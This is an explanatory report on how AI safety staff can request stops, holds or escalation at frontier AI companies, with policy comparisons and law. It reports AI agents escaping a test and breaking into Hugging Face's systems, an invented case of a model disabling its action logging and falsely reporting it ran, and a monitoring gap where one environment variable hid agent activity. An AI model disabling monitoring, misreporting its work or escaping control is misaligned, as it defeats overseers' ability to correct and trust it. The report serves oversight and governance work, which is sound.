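# Stop requests and internal escalation for AI safety staff: how they work, and whether limiting them silences real warnings

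## What is a stop request, and how does it differ from a complaint or a veto?

A stop request is a formal request to halt a named activity or not to begin it. At an AI company, the activity might be a training run, the use of a new model by the company's own staff, or a public release. The person asking may be a safety researcher employed by the company or an outside evaluator. The subject drew wide attention in 2026. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI afterwards promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

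Anyone who can ask for a halt can ask again, so a company may want a repeat limit, a rule that restricts how often someone may make a request or raise the same matter. No published study appears to test such a limit inside an AI company, so most of the evidence on whether it would curb obstruction or silence real warnings comes by analogy from legislatures, regulators and other workplaces. Repeated requests are also less disruptive if they halt nothing, because the company then loses little more than the time it takes to read them.

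In an invented case, a company plans to release a model on Thursday. On Tuesday, an evaluator reading the logs of a long test finds that in three of two hundred runs, the model switched off the program recording its actions, finished its task, and then wrote in its summary that the recording had run throughout. She does not know whether the model would behave this way outside the test, or whether the test is faulty. She wants the company to delay the release until she finds out.

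### From a concern to a veto

She can begin by messaging her manager or the release team. This is a concern, or in everyday speech a complaint. Nobody has to answer it, and the release stays on schedule. Informal warnings sometimes work. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR placed one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's public report describes no formal route for a finding that Anthropic declined to act on. Anthropic still fixed one bug, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it. But fixing a bug disrupts a company's plans much less than postponing a launch.

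If the release team dismisses her concern, she can escalate it by sending it along a set route to people with more authority. Charnock and colleagues suggest a sequence that starts with a senior employee responsible for safety, goes on to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases reaches a government body. The release is still on schedule, but someone who could postpone it now knows about the logs. How much this helps depends on the kind of channel. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for a hypothetical US government project to build human-level AI, separates reporting channels from resolution channels. Leaders learn through a reporting channel that someone disagrees but have little obligation to respond, while a resolution channel commits them to working through the dispute. If the company has only a reporting channel,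 the director can leave her message unopened until Friday without breaking the company's rules.

An employee who makes a stop request asks a particular person for a decision, such as calling off a release planned for Thursday. That person can say no, and if they haven't answered by Thursday, the model goes out anyway, so delay has the same effect as refusal. Safety advice can take this form even at the top of a company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommended safeguards and the company's leadership could reject the recommendation.

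In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) do not count any of this as control. They ask every AI company who can stop a system, and they exclude answers about who can recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns. That is a little severe, because a request that someone must answer in writing makes it harder to go ahead carelessly, and they themselves want companies to record the name of anyone who overrides a warning. Still, they are right that the evaluator's request does not by itself delay Thursday's launch.

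A hold, by contrast, is a temporary halt that takes effect when she files it and lasts until someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. If no one has decided by Thursday, the model does not launch. With only a stop request, it would launch unless someone decided to stop it. Managers can still overrule her, and a decision to go ahead despite a stop request or a hold is called an override.

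A veto keeps a model unreleased for as long as its holder says no, so the people who want the launch have to persuade the holder or fix the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where controllers poll each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch. They would give a similar power to an independent supervisor inside each AI company, who would not report to the chief executive and could block only actions on a short, published list. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, but the halt would be temporary and a board would make the final decision.

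A whistleblower, by contrast, takes information to an authority or the public, and need not ask anyone in the company for anything. If the evaluator writes to a regulator on Wednesday, the release still goes ahead on Thursday unless the regulator has the power to prevent it and acts within a day. Sending findings to a government body counts as escalation rather than whistleblowing if the company and the evaluator agreed beforehand that such findings would go there. Charnock and colleagues treat whistleblowing as a separate protection for the individual, which matters most when there is no agreed route or that route has failed. They want assessment contracts to preserve it.

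### Six choices in any stop procedure

Two companies could both say that their staff can "request a stop" and mean very different things. The meaning depends on who may ask, which actions they may ask to stop, what evidence they need, whether work halts while the request is considered, who decides and by when, and whether the request can be repeated.

Physical workplaces have long had to make these choices. SLAC, an American national laboratory that operates particle accelerators, covers all of them in its six-page *Stop Work Procedure* (2025). The table compares SLAC's rules for imminent dangers with the emergency pause that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for AI training.

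| Choice | SLAC | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Any worker | Any member of the technical staff, however junior |
| Which actions | Any work in the laboratory's facilities | A training run |
| What evidence | Reasonable belief in an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm | Suspicion of an extreme and imminent risk, then a written justification, for example within the hour |
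| Does work halt meanwhile | Yes, even for a hazard that is only perceived | Yes |
| Who decides, and by when | An associate laboratory director, once a division head and two safety officials agree; no deadline | More senior people as the pause lengthens, reaching the board within hours |
| Can the matter come back | Anyone involved can appeal a restart; no limit on new stops | A longer pause needs more senior approval |

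The choices depend on one another. An easy standard of evidence is tolerable at SLAC partly because a named group has to examine each serious stop before work resumes. It would also be tolerable in a procedure with no hold, because a weak request would take up only the time someone spends reading it. A strict standard with no hold is the worst arrangement for the evaluator in the example, because she has two days and proof might take her two weeks.

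Early evidence also tends to look weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, two months before they learned from an audit what it meant. An engineer who had asked for a halt in May could have pointed to little more than some odd traffic.

The SLAC rules also have a weakness. A worker who thinks a restart is unjustified appeals to a safety official and the same associate director who authorised it. When appeals go back to the original decision-maker, a worker may get a real second hearing only by asking again later, with more evidence or when someone else is in charge.

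### Missed dangers and needless halts

Whoever rules on the evaluator's request can miss a danger or halt the launch needlessly. The first happens if the company launches on Thursday and the model starts switching off monitoring in customers' systems. The second happens if the company postpones the launch and the strange behaviour turns out to come from a bug in the test. With the same information, requiring stronger evidence before halting reduces needless halts but lets more dangers through, and requiring weaker evidence does the reverse. Better information can reduce both errors, but collecting it takes the time that the evaluator is asking for.

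A warning can be a false alarm and still be legitimate. It is a false alarm if the danger turns out not to exist, and it is legitimate if it was reasonable given the evidence its author had. Suppose that logs like the evaluator's reveal a real fault one time in five. Then four out of five people who ask for a hold on such evidence will be mistaken, even though they acted reasonably. If a company punishes them, people with similar evidence of a real fault will probably not speak up.

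Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the people who approve releases. They argue that a review after an accident should judge the decision, not its outcome, by asking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. They draw a comparison with a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. An evaluator whose standing depended on the share of her alarms that came true could similarly protect her record by not reporting her weaker concerns.

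Obstruction means using a request or objection to cause delay without reasonably believing in the alleged danger. A researcher who invents a worry to delay a rival team's launch is obstructing, even if the model later proves dangerous. So a manager cannot identify obstruction by checking which warnings proved correct. Counting requests does not work either, because someone who files three times about the same model may be stalling, or the company may have dismissed a sound warning twice.

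Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a project might fear sabotage "under the guise of safety concern". One answer would be to let staff submit pause requests, which a compliance or risk team must review within a short period while the training run continues. But this protects people only if the danger develops more slowly than the review. Researchers still dispute whether an AI system could improve itself to a dangerous level within hours. Since nobody can rule it out, she concludes that the most cautious policy lets all staff halt a run immediately. To guard against sabotage, she would require senior approval for any pause of more than an hour. This doesn't limit the number of halts, so twelve one-hour halts in a row would still stop a run for half a day. A limit on repeat halts might prevent this.

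### Why a stop may have to come before release

A company first pre-trains a model on a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, it shapes how the model behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Staff then use the model for jobs such as writing code and running experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and other work on governance call this use within the developing company internal deployment. Release to customers comes last, if it happens at all.

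Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. During this period, a model may have access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Some internal versions also lack the safety filters that the public version has. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that companies had many times deployed no internal safeguards at all.

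A model in that position can steal weights or corrupt its successor's training before it reaches any customer. The Hugging Face break-in began inside OpenAI's own testing, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

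Companies have stopped work at these earlier stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a pause in internal access to a model built for long tasks, after staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes an August 2026 statement in which OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and said its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work.

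A hold on Thursday's release would keep the model from customers but not from employees, who may have been using it for six weeks. If the evaluator thinks the behaviour is dangerous in itself, she has to ask for a halt to internal use as well, and perhaps to further training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a scheduled hold on internal use. Companies could use a new version internally only for safety testing until a fixed period, at first ten days, had passed since they registered that exact version with an auditor. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give companies a reason to set aside fewer versions for testing. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research and development, so a hold on release would keep a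 new model out of that work too.

Stopping a model is quick once someone gives the instruction. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that training halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The evaluator's logs would not trigger an automatic halt like this, so a person has to give the instruction to stop her model. The company's rules determine whether she can give it herself or has to find someone who will.

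## What can safety staff at AI companies do today when they think work should stop?

Safety staff at the largest AI companies can report a concern, often anonymously, and their employers promise not to punish them for it. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give the power to stop a release to executives, review committees and boards, and work continues while they consider a report from staff.

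Companies do sometimes stop work, but an employee who wants a pause has to persuade somebody senior to order it. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic's chief executive had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

### How a concern travels through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out how employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company can raise concerns. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include weak safeguards, gaps in launch procedures and new risks from a model's growing abilities. The definition would clearly cover the concern of the evaluator who found, two days before launch, that a model was switching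 off its recording program.

OpenAI wants safety staff to raise concerns first in ordinary discussion, such as research meetings or launch reviews, because judging them takes a lot of background. Managers have a duty to listen and to pass serious matters on promptly. Staff who dislike the answer are asked to consider whether the decision-makers meant well, reasoned soundly and debated the matter properly. If they did, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This advice is sensible for most office disputes but less helpful for safety concerns, because a well-meaning team can debate at length and still be wrong about what the model will do.

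She can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line at any time, even before the discussion has failed. The line is a 24-hour reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024, according to the company's announcement of the policy (2026). She can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions, and OpenAI tells staff that it has no access to metadata that would identify them. She may still be identifiable in practice, because if only four people have read the logs, her colleagues can probably guess who made the report.

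The Compliance team then reviews the concern with experts in the subject to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, the matter can end there. The team can also send it up to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (the internal group that recommends safeguards) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI's route is better at delivering overlooked evidence than at correcting a decision-maker who saw the evidence and misjudged it. Suppose the head of the release has read the logs, consulted two specialists and decided that three bad runs in two hundred are tolerable, but the evaluator thinks this is a serious mistake. Compliance could reasonably close the evaluator's case, because the right person made the decision and had the facts. If the head of the release had never seen the logs, the same review might work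 very well, because somebody would now have to show them to him.

OpenAI tells staff that its process for reviewing concerns is not a formal investigation, and that some concerns will not be resolved to the employee's satisfaction. If an employee reports anonymously, Compliance will tell her when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing it. Reporting a concern also doesn't put a launch on hold, so the model can be released before the review is finished. Someone has to examine her report, but nobody has to settle her disagreement with the release team.

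The board committee could help her most. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. But the concerns policy gives her no way to contact the committee directly. Compliance escalates a matter to that level "as appropriate", and OpenAI does not publish criteria for deciding when to do so.

### A misconduct report gets a timetable

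OpenAI treats reports of misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or theft, more formally. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. Serious allegations may go to the board's Audit Committee. Staff may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes if the complaint was about something like retaliation or harassment.

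None of these targets applies to safety concerns, and they would be too slow for the evaluator even if they did. If she reported on Tuesday, the acknowledgement would be due on Thursday, the day of the launch, and the update nearly four weeks later.

A researcher may still prefer to file a misconduct report if she can. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but it lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The process available to her therefore depends on whether the team broke the policy intentionally, and has little to do with how dangerous the model is. If she can show that the release team knowingly skipped a required test, she has grounds for an investigation, but if she thinks the team ran the test badly in good faith, she has only the slower and looser review.

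She could also report what she found as an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations under Californian and EU law, lists employee escalation as one way of detecting an AI safety incident, alongside automated monitoring and user complaints. Staff then follow a response plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how serious it is and whom to notify, and response teams can act to contain it. What the evaluator saw in the logs might well count, because OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls. Reporting it could be her quickest way to get the model restricted, if the response team agrees with her about what the logs mean.

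### Anthropic names the people who decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's web page for the policy (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that follow. Staff who object therefore know whom they have to convince. The policy does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, so it is hard to tell whether the officer can block a decision or only argue against it.

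Staff can object in two ways. The first is to comment on a Risk Report, the document in which Anthropic explains the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Internal experts draft the report, and the company then asks staff for feedback on weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive this feedback with the report. After approving the report, they send the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors.

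This has an advantage over OpenAI's route, because a critic's comments reach the directors without anyone first deciding whether they should. But the comments arrive after the decision. Anthropic also publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so an employee who finds a problem may have no open report to comment on. It does promise an extra analysis when it deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

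The board and the trust must both approve a report before it counts as final if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create. Either body can then in effect veto the report. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a report, and it approves the reviewers.

An Anthropic employee who thinks the company has broken its own policy can file a noncompliance report, anonymously or under her own name. She can choose among recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and correct any breach. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports,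 including unsubstantiated ones, and is told promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), the company published rules in March 2026 that add reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

These procedures are stronger than those OpenAI offers for a safety concern, but they cover less. The evaluator has logs of a model behaving badly, which is not in itself a breach of the policy. She would have a case if, for example, the last Risk Report described monitoring that the logs show is missing. Even then, Anthropic has kept the option of reporting such a change later instead of reversing it.

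An employee who thought Anthropic should stop work might have had a better case under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. An employee could have reported a failure to pause as a breach. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. It now commits to delay only in narrow conditions, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads its competitors in highly capable models but cannot yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. An employee who thinks the company should stop is now usually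 disputing a judgement rather than reporting a breach, and the noncompliance process was not designed to settle such disputes.

Anthropic has kept some protections that make it easier to start a dispute. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. It also has to show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to show them to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal cuts. The change may be a sensible security measure in a growing company, but fewer people can now notice if something in the full report is wrong.

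### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published much less guidance for its staff. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes in detail which abilities make a model dangerous, but covers governance in a single paragraph. Google states there that it has clearly allocated responsibilities across the organisation, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and "escalation procedures", but it does not describe the procedures. Elsewhere, an "appropriate governance function" accepts certain risks and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but the framework does not identify either. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed other changes but called the new governance section thin.

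Google's 2026 update on responsible AI identifies one of these bodies as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. It also describes a separate AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Launch Review forum could therefore decline to approve Thursday's launch, but it is unclear how an employee outside the forum would get her logs onto its agenda.

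The evaluator could at least cite Google's framework, which includes a warning level for models that can understand their own situation and get around basic oversight. That is close to what she saw. When a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses, and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. But Google requires a finding of acceptable risk only for external release and high-risk internal use, so a researcher could not rely on this requirement to stop further training.

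Two recent reports suggest that some Google staff worry about their independence. In August, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less able to identify risks in new models. A safety reviewer whose managers also handle lobbying may find it harder to press for an embarrassing delay, though such a move need not weaken anyone's judgement. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among DeepMind staff in London with legally binding limits on what they may say.

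Governance and transparency is one of the five parts of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The earlier version 1.1 divided the process into planning, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding. Meta wrote that a finding at any stage "might" prompt discussion in a centralised review involving senior decision-makers, which left managers free to choose which findings to escalate.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced its own policy with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) on 30 June, covering the development, deployment and release of models such as Grok. A former engineer's lawsuit suggests how informal objection can go there. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Devin Kim alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about safety, and that the company dismissed him shortly before he was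 due to present the issue to its leaders.

The table compares three companies on the six choices in any stop procedure. Only these three have published rules that allow a reasonably full comparison. "Not stated" means that Google's framework does not cover that choice.

| Choice | OpenAI, safety concern | Anthropic, noncompliance report | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Staff, interns, agents and others who provide services | Any member of staff | Not stated |
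| Which actions | Anything in its AI technology that could cause harm | Possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not stated |
| What evidence | Reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention | No threshold for reporting; correction follows if investigators substantiate it | Not stated |
| Does work halt meanwhile | No hold | No hold | No hold stated |
| Who decides, and by when | Compliance and experts decide whether to escalate; no deadline | The company investigates "promptly"; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment | Launch Review forum approves model releases; timetable for objections not stated |
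| Can the matter come back | No limit and no described appeal | No limit and no described appeal | Not stated |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a formal process for employees to request a stop. Employees report a danger or a breach, and the company decides what to do. A report can include a request to delay a launch, but nobody has to approve or refuse that request. A reviewer can agree with every fact in the report without changing the schedule.

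### Does anyone outside know who has the final say?

At the end of 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, looked at this problem across the industry by grading twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each company on each criterion, and gave the passages that supported the score, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

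The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. In governance, the part that matters most to an employee with a warning, it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%. That large gap is a hopeful sign, because companies could close much of it by copying what others in the industry have already written down.

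Most of the companies described major steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic documented such a position. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

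These figures measure companies' written frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may behave better or worse than its framework. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they scored whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Low marks against standards from aviation also partly reflect how young AI risk management is. It is still fair to grade the documents on who can say no, because an evaluator with only two days has to know in advance whom to call, and an unwritten practice will not help a new employee.

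The scores are also a year old. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the twelve frameworks, includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, and both companies have since replaced them. Anthropic's current policy is clear about who makes the final decision, except when the two deciders disagree. Google added its paragraph on governance after the assessment, but the paragraph still doesn't identify the person who decides.

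### What the law adds

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argues in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that staff can detect risks much better than a regulator could, because the technology changes fast and few people outside the companies understand it. It adds that in other industries whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures are encouraging, but the comparison is loose because fraud breaks a rule and an investigator can usually check the accounts. A researcher who suspects that a model will misbehave may have no broken rule to point to.

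California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since the start of 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have more duties.

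It is hard to list the companies this covers. In late January 2026 the institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, also names Google and Anthropic among the developers that Californian and EU rules govern. The sources probably disagree because companies publish little about how much computing power they use. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it.

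The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator is covered if the company employs her. A product engineer who came across the same logs by accident might not be covered, and an outside assessor would not be. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a person inside the company with the power to act, or punish her for doing so.

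She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three strange runs in two hundred may not meet that standard, at least until someone works out what the model could do with real access to important systems.

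Large frontier developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), the channel should be accessible, confidential and monitored by trained people. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

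The quarterly rule could matter at OpenAI, where company policy lets Compliance decide whether a safety concern reaches the board. If a concern meets SB 53's test, it has to reach the directors whether or not Compliance thinks it should. That gives them a chance to notice if the company closes six similar reports in a row. The rule is still too slow to help by Thursday, because the evaluator might not get her first update until the middle of the next month, and the directors might not hear of her report until three months after the launch.

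SB 53 also gives the safety frameworks some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording protects the company, because neither an employee nor the attorney general can easily show that it broke a promise to do something "as appropriate".

The EU's general whistleblower directive, 2019/1937, requires organisations with 50 or more workers to provide internal reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects a wider group than SB 53 does. In the EU appendix to its concerns policy, OpenAI lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants, trainees and former employees among the people it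 may have to protect, so an outside evaluator could qualify.

The directive also protects some people who go public. Ordinarily, a person must first report inside the company or to an authority and wait for the legal deadline to pass without appropriate action. She can skip the wait if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An evaluator in Paris who thought the danger serious enough could therefore publish a warning on Wednesday, but she would have only two days' evidence, and a court might later disagree that the danger was imminent. She would also have to be careful about what she included, because OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

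The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. They also promise to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year, and not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks. If a company finds that the risks from a model are unacceptable, it has to take measures such as withholding or restricting the model. An employee can supply evidence that the risks are unacceptable, but the company decides whether they are.

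Other American legislation adds less protection for staff. New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees there would depend on the state's general labour law. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would bar retaliation against people who report dangers or violations involving AI. Well after California's law took effect, Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* still described "a long road ahead" for protecting people who raise concerns.

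States seem unlikely to pass laws soon that give staff the power to halt work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals had made little progress, while legislatures had passed more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published any policy that gives ordinary staff the right to stop a training run, so a law modelled on their practice would not include that right either.

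### Halting work and asking again

Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive gives an employee the right to halt a training run, an internal use or a release. Both protect her after she speaks up, but leave the decision about the model to the company or, in some cases, a regulator. Among the company policies, OpenAI's comes closest to a personal right to stop, because it prohibits retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct. If the evaluator believed that the launch deliberately broke a safety policy, she could refuse to work on it. This protection is useful, especially if the company needs her signature. If it doesn't, a colleague can finish the work and the company can still release the model on Thursday.

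Neither SB 53 nor the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic limit how many times a person can raise the same concern. OpenAI's definition of good faith seems to leave room for a second attempt, since it protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". That can be true of a concern that Compliance has already reviewed. The definition works as a rule against obstruction because it ends protection for anyone who raises something she knows to be false or misleading, regardless of how often she has written.

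The EU directive contains something like a repeat limit, though it applies to public authorities, not companies. Member states may allow an authority to close a repetitive report if it has already dealt with the matter and the new report adds no meaningful new information. The authority must first assess the report properly and then give its reasons, and it can't close the case if new facts or new law justify a different response. A person can therefore keep sending the same warning but can't oblige the authority to investigate it again from the beginning.

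Repeated reports at OpenAI or Anthropic don't delay any work, so neither company would gain much today from limiting them further. The argument for a limit would be stronger if a report put the work on hold.

Permission to report again does not by itself get the evaluator a different answer. At OpenAI, a second report goes back to the Compliance team that handled the first, with the same instruction to check who decided and what they knew. The team has little reason to change its mind unless she has found something new in the logs or can show that the decision-makers never saw the logs.

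## Can outside auditors stop anything?

An outside evaluator who found the same logs could not delay Thursday's launch either, though she might reach the board more easily. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything." No large AI company has announced that an outsider may halt its training, internal use or releases.

Outsiders can now see much more than they used to. Until 2026 they mostly tested models remotely before release, through the kind of API that customers use. Those tests show how a model responds, but not what permissions the company's staff give it or whether anybody reads the monitoring alerts. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the company's offices, where they can attack its monitoring systems, interview the engineers who run them and compare internal documents with what they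 observe.

Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. American law is strictest for slaughterhouses, which may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so work must stop if the inspector leaves. An AI company can keep training even if its evaluators are absent.

### The first two assessments

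In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic for the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems. The bug that Anthropic fixed within a day concerned subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Nobody was monitoring the subagents' calls.

METR also found a flaw in how Anthropic sorted its agents' activity. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, gave the activity a different label and removed it from monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

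This was a one-off visit, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. METR included the results in a wider report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could publish without the companies' approval, but it noted that the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how the agents had behaved. They had planned two days, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits so they could clear up questions about earlier drafts of their report. They asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

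METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms of the work. METR and Redwood still published a detailed report, in which they explained how much the redactions mattered.

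These cases are good evidence that outsiders can find flaws a company has missed. They show little about how a company responds when an evaluator asks for something burdensome, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to resist fixing the subagent bug, and at OpenAI the harm had already happened. OpenAI did temporarily slow its model development, at what it called "great cost", but Charnock and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the incident, not to an evaluator's request.

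### Where an evaluator can take a finding

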